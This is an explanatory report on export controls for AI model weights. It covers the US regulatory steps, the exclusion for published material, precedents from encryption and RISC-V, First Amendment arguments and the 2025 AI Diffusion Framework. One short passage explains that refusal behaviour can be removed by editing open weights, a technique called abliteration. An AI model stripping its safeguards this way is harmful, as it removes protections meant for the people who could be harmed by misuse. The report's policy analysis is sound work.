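# Export controls on AI model weights and the future of open frontier releases

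## How export controls work and why published weights are a hard case

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. States first used these rules for weapons and later extended them to dual-use items, which are civilian products with military applications, such as machine tools, computer chips and encryption software. In January 2025 the United States created a control for the weights of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the files that make a model work. In October 2026 China published draft technology export rules that also cover AI models. Such controls are hardest to apply to developers who publish their weights for anyone to download, because export permissions cover sending a particular item to a particular recipient, and there is no obvious way to extend them to a release that anyone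 can receive.

### Weights, API access and open release

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. The trained weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files, suitable software and enough powerful chips can run the model or change it by training it further.

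Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. Because the customer never holds the weights, the developer can filter requests, close an account, or withdraw the model from a whole country. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain licences before offering its two newest models to any foreign person. Most of the world lost both and regained access to one only on 1 July, as the National Law Review reports.

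Four days after that order, the Beijing company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights, for which there is no comparable way to shut off access. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, queried the American models through APIs. But it downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and ran it on servers CAISI rented. Z.ai had no part in the testing and no means of preventing it.

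A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control over its safeguards. A closed developer can run filters around the model on its own servers, but those filters are not part of the weights. The weights do include the model's trained habit of refusing certain requests, which a user can remove by editing them, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with prompts alone, and therefore treated the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

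A developer also cannot take back a release. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that a developer might delete the files from its official page to comply formally, but copies would remain online and the deletion would have no practical effect. Others also build new models from released weights. Singapore's flagship model SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think both use versions of Qwen, the open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the National Law Review. To be effective, a control on a given set of weights has to apply before they are first uploaded.

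### The steps of a licence

In the United States three departments divide the work. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, traces the authority of BIS to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which the bureau issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter's obligations turn on a few facts, which BIS's *Part 732* sets out as questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (A fifth concerns the recipient's other activities.)

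Suppose an American developer wants to place a copy of a closed model's weights in a Brazilian data centre run by a local firm. The developer must first establish whether the weights are "subject to the EAR". Everything in the United States and everything of US origin is, unless an exclusion applies. An item can be subject to the regulations and still not need a licence.

The exporter next classifies the item by finding the entry that fits it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The weights of advanced closed models would fall under ECCN 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Framework created in January 2025 but BIS does not currently enforce. Items that fit no entry fall into a residual class called EAR99.

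The entry gives the reasons for control. For most entries, the exporter then looks up the destination on a chart of countries, where an "X" in the relevant column means that the shipment needs a licence. Some entries have their own list of destinations instead. Next, the exporter checks the recipient and the end use, even for EAR99 items, because a harmless product may still need a licence if the buyer is on a restricted list or intends to build missiles. If a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a class of transactions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence.

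BIS can refuse a licence, approve it, or approve it with conditions. In January 2026, the Commerce Department opened case-by-case review for sales of one class of advanced chip to China. The National Law Review reports that the department required nine certifications, including a commitment by cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. In the Brazilian case, officials can find out who owns the data centre, who has keys to the building and which customers the operator serves, and they can hold the developer to its promises.

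### Exports without a border crossing

The deemed export rule is one of two doctrines that extend the system well beyond shipments from American soil. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person who releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to the country of that foreigner's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The definition covers "technology" and source code but excludes object code, the compiled, machine-readable form of a program. Weights don't closely resemble either source code or object code. The 2025 entry, 4E091, classed them as technology (marked by the "E"), so a laboratory could need a licence before an engineer on a work visa handled the files, even inside the laboratory's own building.

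The other is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to things made abroad with specified American technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from it. BIS's *Part 734* still contains a version for model weights. It covers listed weights produced at a facility outside the United States if the facility, or an essential part of it, consists of listed advanced chips or computers that are subject to the EAR. It applies whatever country the weights are sent to, and it includes fine-tuned or compressed copies. Because so much of the world's AI training runs on American-designed chips, enforcing this provision would subject many foreign closed models to American licensing.

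### The published exclusion

Despite this reach, the EAR have one large exclusion, in section 734.3(b)(3), for information and software that "are published, as described in § 734.7". As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines published material as unclassified technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It lists "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public" as one way to do this.

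The exclusion applies first, so an exporter who qualifies never reaches the control list, the country chart or the checks on recipients. Americans still may not support weapons proliferation, whatever the status of the material. The exclusion also overrides the foreign direct product rule. According to BIS's account of the steps, foreign-made technology or software that is publicly available is outside the regulations too. That would exempt a Chinese open-weight model trained on American chips.

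American practice has been to exclude technology from export control even when the export itself is what publishes it. This matters for model weights because they are still private at the moment of the first upload, so the exclusion for published technology might otherwise cover only later copies. Under an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), a scientist needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". British law appears stricter. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), a guide for UK universities, warns that an intention to publish does not put controlled research data in the public domain, and that exporting it before publication may break the law.

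The usual justification for excluding published material from export controls is that a licence achieves nothing once everyone has the material. This justification covers only copies made after the first upload. Before that upload, refusing a licence could still keep the weights private, so exempting it requires another reason, such as the value of open research or free speech.

BIS can also narrow the exclusion, and it has done so twice. Files posted online that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun remain subject to the EAR, as does published encryption software unless it meets extra criteria. The structure of the regulations would allow a third carve-out for model weights, though opponents could challenge it in court.

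### A licence with nobody to name

If such a carve-out existed, with no licence exception, the developer of an open release would face the same questions as in the Brazilian case. The developer could say what the item is. The destination would be everywhere, including embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. The developer could not know who would receive the files, since people who download them will pass them on, and the end use would be whatever those people chose. Apart from what the item is, none of these facts would exist at the time of the application.

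A developer in this position might try to restrict who can download the weights, using BIS's encryption rules as a model. Under those rules, putting controlled code online counts as an export unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include checking each requester's internet address, notifying them of the controls and getting their acknowledgement. The developer would then have something like a list of recipients. But if recipients may not pass the files on, the release is not open in the ordinary sense, and one careless or dishonest recipient among thousands is enough to make the weights public anyway.

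Alternatively, the agency could license publication itself. It would then have to set aside country, recipient and end use, and decide only whether the model is too dangerous for anyone to have. That question is coherent, but it belongs to prepublication review, and export licensing procedures give officials little help in answering it. If the agency is unwilling to license on those terms, requiring a licence without an exception amounts to a ban on publishing.

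The exclusion avoids this but produces an odd result. A developer needs permission to place one guarded copy in a friendly country but needs none to publish the same files to the whole world. Likewise, a note in the regulations makes explicit that research results become subject to the EAR when a company decides to keep them proprietary. This could mean that the exclusion is a loophole or that controls on weights are a poor tool. Cremean leans towards the second view and argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. ECRA requires officials to weigh what foreign countries are developing, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. For open weights, the first and third factors depend largely on whether somebody else would publish a comparable model.

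### Four possible outcomes

A control on publishing weights could have four effects, which can occur together. Developers might stop releasing weights. They might release weaker models, either smaller ones or ones with some ability removed, such as skill at finding software flaws. They might release the same models later, after a review. Developers in other countries, beyond the control's reach, might continue to release weights openly.

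| Outcome | What would show it | What else could produce the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Releases stop | Developers that used to publish their best model keep its successors closed, and no comparable open model appears elsewhere | A commercial decision to sell access |
| Releases weaken | The published version is smaller than the model the developer hosts, or fails at tasks the hosted one can do | The cost of serving large models; competitors that could copy the best version |
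| Releases come later | The interval between a model's launch and the publication of its weights grows | Engineering problems; a wish to earn money from the model first |
| Releases move | The strongest new open weights come from countries without the control, while developers under it publish less | Foreign laboratories that were improving anyway |

The right-hand column is a real obstacle. In spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model proprietary for the first time, and some observers, including Webster, wondered whether Beijing was behind the decision. But the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai then kept publishing theirs, which suggested that Alibaba's decision was company strategy. One developer's change of course is therefore weak evidence of government influence. The evidence would be much stronger if several developers under one government changed course soon after a new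 rule and their foreign competitors did not.

One recent release gives a rough baseline for the delay between launching a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, eleven days later. If delays of several months became normal after an export control took effect, it would be hard to attribute them to engineering.

### Who publishes open weights, and how far they trail

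In late 2026 the strongest open weights come mostly from the Chinese laboratories Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Webster wrote in the summer that they supplied practically all up-to-date open language models. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France also release open weights, but the leading American developers do not publish their best models, and the National Law Review places Mistral's flagship below the frontier. Chinese models also accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Its customers compare models before choosing, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of overall AI use.

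Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary by evaluator. In an evaluation of 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing in which each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated these values from results in five fields and compared each model with the trend of leading American models over time.

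On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The difference was small in mathematics but large on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models that were only two months old.

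CAISI's July assessment found a smaller lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release in June and rated it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In offensive cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months old. Kimi K3 did better still, but it trailed the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 28.5 for those American models.

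Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for cyber skills alone at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leading open model.

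Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve them badly. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and reproduced one of the company's published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's longer estimate. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair estimate for the first half of 2026. With lags this short, the third outcome matters more than it may seem to. On Epoch's figure, a licensing review that held weights back for four months would double the gap between open and closed models.

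## 1991 to 2020: what happened when encryption code and chip designs met export controls

For most of the 1990s, the United States tried to control the export of encryption software, which, like model weights, anyone can copy. The software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as missiles and tanks. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), said the reason was that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the US government.

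### From PGP to the rule of January 2000

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Copies soon reached the internet and spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and a conviction would not have reversed its spread.

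Exporting encryption source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, required a licence if the code was on a floppy disk but not if it was in a printed book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a new PGP version in a set of books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program. Officials had anticipated this and, according to the Ninth Circuit, had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

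Nobody could publish a frontier model's weights as a printed book. A trillion 16-bit weights, each printed as four characters, would fill a billion pages at 4,000 characters a page. If the United States ever required a licence to post weights online, an exemption for print would be useless to frontier developers.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002), carried out the change. The new rules were hardly looser for people who wanted to publish code. They treated posting encryption code online as an export, as the rules for controlled code still do, and denied it the exclusion that applied to other published software. Officials had 90 days to decide an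 application or refer it to the President, and there was no deadline after a referral.

The government dropped most of its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to private customers abroad, except in embargoed countries. The rules were simpler for publicly available source code that carried no licensing fee or royalty. Its publisher did not need a prior review and only had to notify the government in writing of the web address, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000).

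This dealt with the problem of a licence that names no recipient, because officials stopped asking who would receive the code. Under the rule, posting code where anyone could download it also did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country. In return, the government got a list of addresses, which showed what was public but gave it no chance to intervene. The same arrangement for weights would barely slow an open release. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) also relaxed controls on mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, which companies could now send to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

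It is hard to say how much the courts contributed. The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after a court ruled against the old one, but software companies had been lobbying for the change for years, and Congress was considering bills to force it.

### What developers did while the controls lasted

Weaker releases were the most visible of the four outcomes set out earlier. Netscape, the leading browser company of the time, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the domestic version had about 3 × 10^26 (2^88) times as many. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version in about eight days, using a network of ordinary workstations. Many servers and browsers continued to accept export-grade keys after the policy ended, and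 in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

Some encryption work moved abroad. Theo de Raadt founded OpenBSD, a free operating system, in Calgary in 1995. Because Canada did not restrict the export of free encryption software, the project could build strong encryption into the system and distribute it worldwide. Programmers in the United States worked on other parts and left the encryption to colleagues elsewhere. The code could enter the United States freely because US law controlled only exports. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, the forerunner of the OpenSSL library that later secured much of the web.

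American companies also developed encryption products overseas and imported them, according to The Ethical Spectacle's *Encryption's Bounty*, a commentary on the *Bernstein* case. It describes this as a response to business customers turning to foreign products with stronger encryption. The commentary gives no figures, so it is evidence that this happened but not of how much business moved.

Some people also published less, or nothing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, declared that the munitions rules had led him to censor his own work. He made that statement in support of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the government, and it can't show how many others held back. Delay is easier to document for individuals. Bernstein sued in February 1995, almost five years before a new rule let people post source code after a simple notification. The public still had access to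 strong encryption throughout, through PGP and related foreign programs.

The developers of leading open-weight models are nearly all companies, so they would probably respond to export controls more like Netscape than like the volunteers who wrote encryption software. Netscape had offices, shareholders and customers that the US government could reach, so it shipped a product with weaker encryption. Volunteers could pass the forbidden part of a project to someone in another country.

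### Bernstein, Junger and the status of source code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Whether it limits export controls on software depends partly on whether code counts as speech. Appeals courts first ruled on that question in the encryption disputes.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and two programs. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of it, and exempted the paper only after he sued. The government argued before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can direct a computer without informing anyone. A three-judge panel rejected this argument by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use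 source code to explain ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose First Amendment protection because it can also direct a computer.

The majority then considered the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before publication. American courts presume that such requirements are unconstitutional. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case of 1965 about film censorship, one can survive if it meets these conditions:

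- The restraint lasts only for a brief, specified period.
- A court can review it quickly.
- The government has to go to court to suppress the speech, and has to prove its case there.

The majority struck down the encryption rules because they allowed indefinite delay, provided no judicial review of a refusal, and gave officials no clear criteria. It stressed that the holding was narrow and noted that much software "surely is not" expressive.

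Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He argued that most people who export encryption code want it to work and have no interest in discussing it, so the regulations governed conduct. In Nelson's view, Bernstein could still have claimed that the regulations were unconstitutional when applied to his own academic work, but he could not attack the whole scheme on behalf of everyone it covered. Judge Bright joined the majority but conceded Nelson's point about the code's function.

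In September 1999, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which deprived it of legal force. Accounts of how the case ended differ. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his code. The case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* mentions no settlement. According to that history, the government changed its regulations, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because the trial judge found that he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The second account is probably safer to rely on because it is more detailed and includes the court docket.

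Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials found that four of the five programs he submitted were subject to export controls. They cleared the printed first chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

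But the judges did not strike down the controls. They pointed towards intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest, that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it. They added that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange. The record did not show whether it did in this case, so they sent the case back to the trial court to consider under the new regulations.

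Neither decision therefore settles how courts should treat weights. One has no legal force, and the other applies only to source code and leaves open how much protection source code gets.

### Are weights speech?

The judges in both cases relied mostly on the fact that people write source code and other people read it. The comparison between source code and model weights is weakest on this point. Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, and a trained programmer could follow it. Nobody writes a model's weights one by one or can learn much by reading them.

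Rozenshtein, a law professor, makes this his main argument. He argues that weights can run to billions of numbers that mean nothing even to a skilled engineer until a computer runs or analyses them, and that their main use is to make a machine do something. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who had criticised *Junger*. The best way to explain a new padlock might be to hand someone the lock, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. If every object counted as expressing ideas about itself, the First Amendment would cover everything. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as when a control stops people from using a model at all, or when someone publishes weights to protest against regulation.

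The lawyer Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He points out that weights are data, which separate algorithms use to produce an answer. In a language model, those data represent a huge body of human speech that the developer has carefully selected. A model trained only on one news channel's transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on a rival's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expression, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a language model differently. On his reading, a law aimed at such models would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

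Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM either. This comparison seems weaker than his point about selection, because decoding a disc returns the song or text that somebody recorded, while running a model produces text that depends on the user's request and that its developer may never have seen. Paradis acknowledges the difference but argues that it doesn't matter under existing doctrine.

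His argument from selection is limited because a control triggered by training compute, or by a model's skill at breaking into networks, would not single out the editorial choices developers make in training. A control based on the opinions or information in a model's answers would be easier to challenge. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current proposals to restrict what AI systems may say are based on content and fail strict scrutiny. How a government defines dangerous models could therefore matter as much as the legal status of weights in general.

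The *Bernstein* majority valued source code partly because other scientists could compile it and test the result. Researchers do something similar when they download a model and examine it, which is another argument for applying the *Bernstein* reasoning to open weights. Kerr's padlock analogy partly answers this argument too, since people can also test a lock by taking it apart. But even Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which argues that most AI safety laws do not regulate speech, accepts that weights may have some First Amendment dimension.

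A court could accept that model weights are speech and still uphold controls on them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that source code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the code did. A court that applied this reasoning to weights would consider how strong the evidence of danger is and whether a narrower control would be enough. That approach seems more likely than a ruling that weights have no protection or that the government may never restrict them.

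### A licence with safeguards

Vagle (October 2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way.

*Freedman* indicates what such protections would involve. Officials would publish the grounds on which they could refuse a release, and they would decide by a fixed date. To block a release, they would have to bring evidence to a judge, who would rule quickly. Current export law gives a rejected applicant few of these protections. ECRA exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, and Cremean finds that courts generally uphold export agencies' decisions.

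The safeguards would help most by limiting delay. A developer could plan around a thirty-day review, but an open-ended one might outlast the model's commercial life. The safeguards would also make it harder for officials to turn a licence requirement into a ban by leaving applications unanswered.

If Rozenshtein's 2024 argument is right, the Constitution does not generally require these protections, and the government would be accepting deadlines and a burden of proof that it could avoid. If Paradis's argument from the same year is right, the restriction itself must also pass strict scrutiny, so good procedure is not enough. The protections would also be hard to apply in practice. A film censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do, and some of the evidence may be secret. A short deadline could force officials to approve models they do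 not understand or to go to court with a weak case.

None of this defeats the proposal. Safeguards would slow the administration of a licensing law somewhat, but they would give the law a better chance of surviving if courts later treat weights as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a study of model licensing and of secrecy rules for AI research, supports the premise that some constitutional protection would still leave room for regulation.

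### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

In the other precedent, an organisation relocated before any export control applied to it. RISC-V is an open instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Researchers at Berkeley began work on it in 2010 and published it for anyone to use without a fee. An American non-profit, the RISC-V Foundation, maintained the standard.

In May 2019 the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist. The British firm Arm, which licenses a proprietary instruction set that competes with RISC-V, suspended business with Huawei because some of Arm's designs contained American technology. RISC-V faced no such restriction. But the RISC-V Foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that November that members outside the United States were worried about political disruption, and that the foundation would move to Switzerland.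 By March 2020 it had become a Swiss association, RISC-V International.

RISC-V's move to Switzerland changed the legal home of the association that admits members and approves the official specifications, but most of the engineering stayed where it was. The people who write the specifications work for companies and universities in the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere. The companies that design chips around the standard, often as closed commercial products, did not move either. They are still subject to their own countries' export laws, so an American firm needs a licence to send controlled chip technology to China, wherever the association is registered. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict American work on RISC-V with China, and the association's Swiss registration would not have prevented such a restriction.

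Of the four outcomes, this looks most like a move abroad, although only the organisation's registration moved. Registration abroad gave foreign members some assurance that Washington could not easily direct the organisation itself. An AI company that registered in Zurich but kept training in Texas would gain less. Its weights would be in the United States when training finished, so a US control could apply to them until the company published them.

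### Code needs people, a frontier model also needs a cluster

OpenBSD's programmers could write encryption in Calgary because they needed little besides skill and ordinary computers. A control on American programmers had no effect on equally capable programmers in Canada or Australia. The RISC-V specifications also took few resources to write and copy. A frontier model developer, however, needs a large cluster of advanced chips, and a government can locate the cluster, restrict the sale of its chips and put conditions on its owner. This makes it much harder for the developer to have someone abroad do the restricted part of the work.

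Unlike writing encryption code, making a model requires a computing cluster, but anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on without one. The encryption precedent is therefore a good guide to how little a government can do after the first upload, but a poor guide to whether new open models would appear elsewhere, because that depends on who already has the chips.

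## 2023 to January 2025: the AI Diffusion Framework and its exemption for published weights

Training a frontier model requires a computing cluster, so a government can measure how much computation the training used. Because developers set a budget of arithmetic operations before a large training run, officials can write a threshold into a rule and expect developers to know whether a model will exceed it. The United States first used such a threshold in 2023, to decide which models companies had to report. In January 2025 it used the same threshold to decide which weights needed an export licence, but exempted published weights.

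### A reporting threshold and a study of open weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the government how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests, but they did not need permission to train, sell or publish it.

The usual way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text) and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold, a developer would need about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed.

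In May 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering export controls to keep the most advanced closed models from China and Russia, and that it might use the threshold from the executive order. The order had also requested a separate study of open models, which the department assigned to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), its office for telecommunications and internet policy.

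NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024. The "dual-use" models in the title are those that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, or evade human control. Under the definition NTIA used, a model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses, which is appropriate for open weights because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

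The study examined marginal risk, meaning the harm an open release makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. NTIA took public comments, reviewed research on weapons, cyberattacks and fake sexual images, and weighed these risks against the benefits to competition, research and small companies. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, test models and prepare to act if the risks grew.

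A developer can't take back a release, so if monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, officials can only act on the next one. The advice to monitor makes most sense if dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, giving testers some months to find them before an open model catches up. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024, but it depends on open models continuing to lag behind closed ones.

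### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called the restrictions in this entry the first-ever export controls on AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the "parameters" of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, which in practice means its weights. The count of operations included later training, such as fine-tuning, but excluded collecting and curating the training data. The exclusion mattered because developers often train a small model on a large model's answers. If generating those answers counted as preparing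 data, a company could transfer much of what a controlled model had learned to a smaller model that fell below the threshold.

BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. More computation tends to produce a better model when the design is held fixed, but designs change, and NTIA had pointed out six months earlier that performance also depends on a model's architecture, training procedures and data.

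BIS also had a practical reason for choosing 10^26. Copies of models below that threshold were already stored on servers around the world, and foreign developers had comparable models, so BIS expected a control on them to fail. Government experts thought the next generation of models, above the threshold, would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous uses.

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence, as did passing them from one foreign country to another or between parties within a foreign country. The bureau's explanation of the rule is inconsistent about how officials would have judged applications. One passage describes a presumption of denial, meaning that officials start from a refusal, for "every" application, while a later one describes a presumption of approval for a list of allied countries. The regulatory text, reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*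 (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, applies the presumption of denial to recipients with headquarters outside those countries. This text is the better guide because it has legal force and the explanation does not.

The American developer in the earlier example, who wanted to place closed weights in a Brazilian firm's data centre, would therefore probably have been refused. BIS said it was this strict because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model, and because anyone who obtained the files could copy them with ordinary computers. The Brazilian firm could still have used the model through an API, since the Framework placed no new restrictions on API access. BIS wanted to control where the files were, and it saw remote access as the way for the rest of the world to benefit.

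The Framework also softened the deemed export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer counts as an export. It exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. A Brazilian engineer on the staff of an American laboratory could therefore work with the weights without the licence that a visiting researcher from a Brazilian university might have needed.

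### Allied countries and storage security

The allied list included the United States and eighteen other places, among them Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe. Israel, India, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were not on it. Companies from listed places could receive controlled weights without a licence under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception was still in the official code in August 2026.

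Eligibility for the exception depended on where the company was headquartered as well as where the weights were stored. An American cloud provider could use it to keep a copy in its own data centre in São Paulo, but a Brazilian company in the same city could not, and neither could that company's subsidiary in London. Nobody could use the exception to place weights in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

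To use it, a company also had to store the weights securely. The conditions, set out in the text that AGORA reproduces, are close to those for sensitive government data:

- An accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year that the data centre met a federal standard for high-risk systems. Rooms housing the servers could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm that brought guards within 15 minutes.
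- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface. If someone could extract the weights through it in six months or less, the interface had to be a narrow API.
- People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could not enter unescorted. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting.

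The limit on data leaving the building was strict. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which a connection carrying about 127 kilobytes a second could move in six months. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

The same supplement ends with a short paragraph headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which nothing in "this document" applies to or prevents the deliberate publication of weights, data or code. A company could therefore be required to keep a model in a windowless room in São Paulo and still be free to post it online. The paragraph also suggests that the first upload is not itself a controlled export, although "this document" may refer only to the security guidelines.

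### Weights trained abroad

A control limited to American weights would have given developers a reason to train elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that nobody could train a model above 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. It therefore wrote the foreign direct product rule described earlier, which brought closed models trained abroad on such chips under American jurisdiction and kept them there even if they were later trained further on other hardware.

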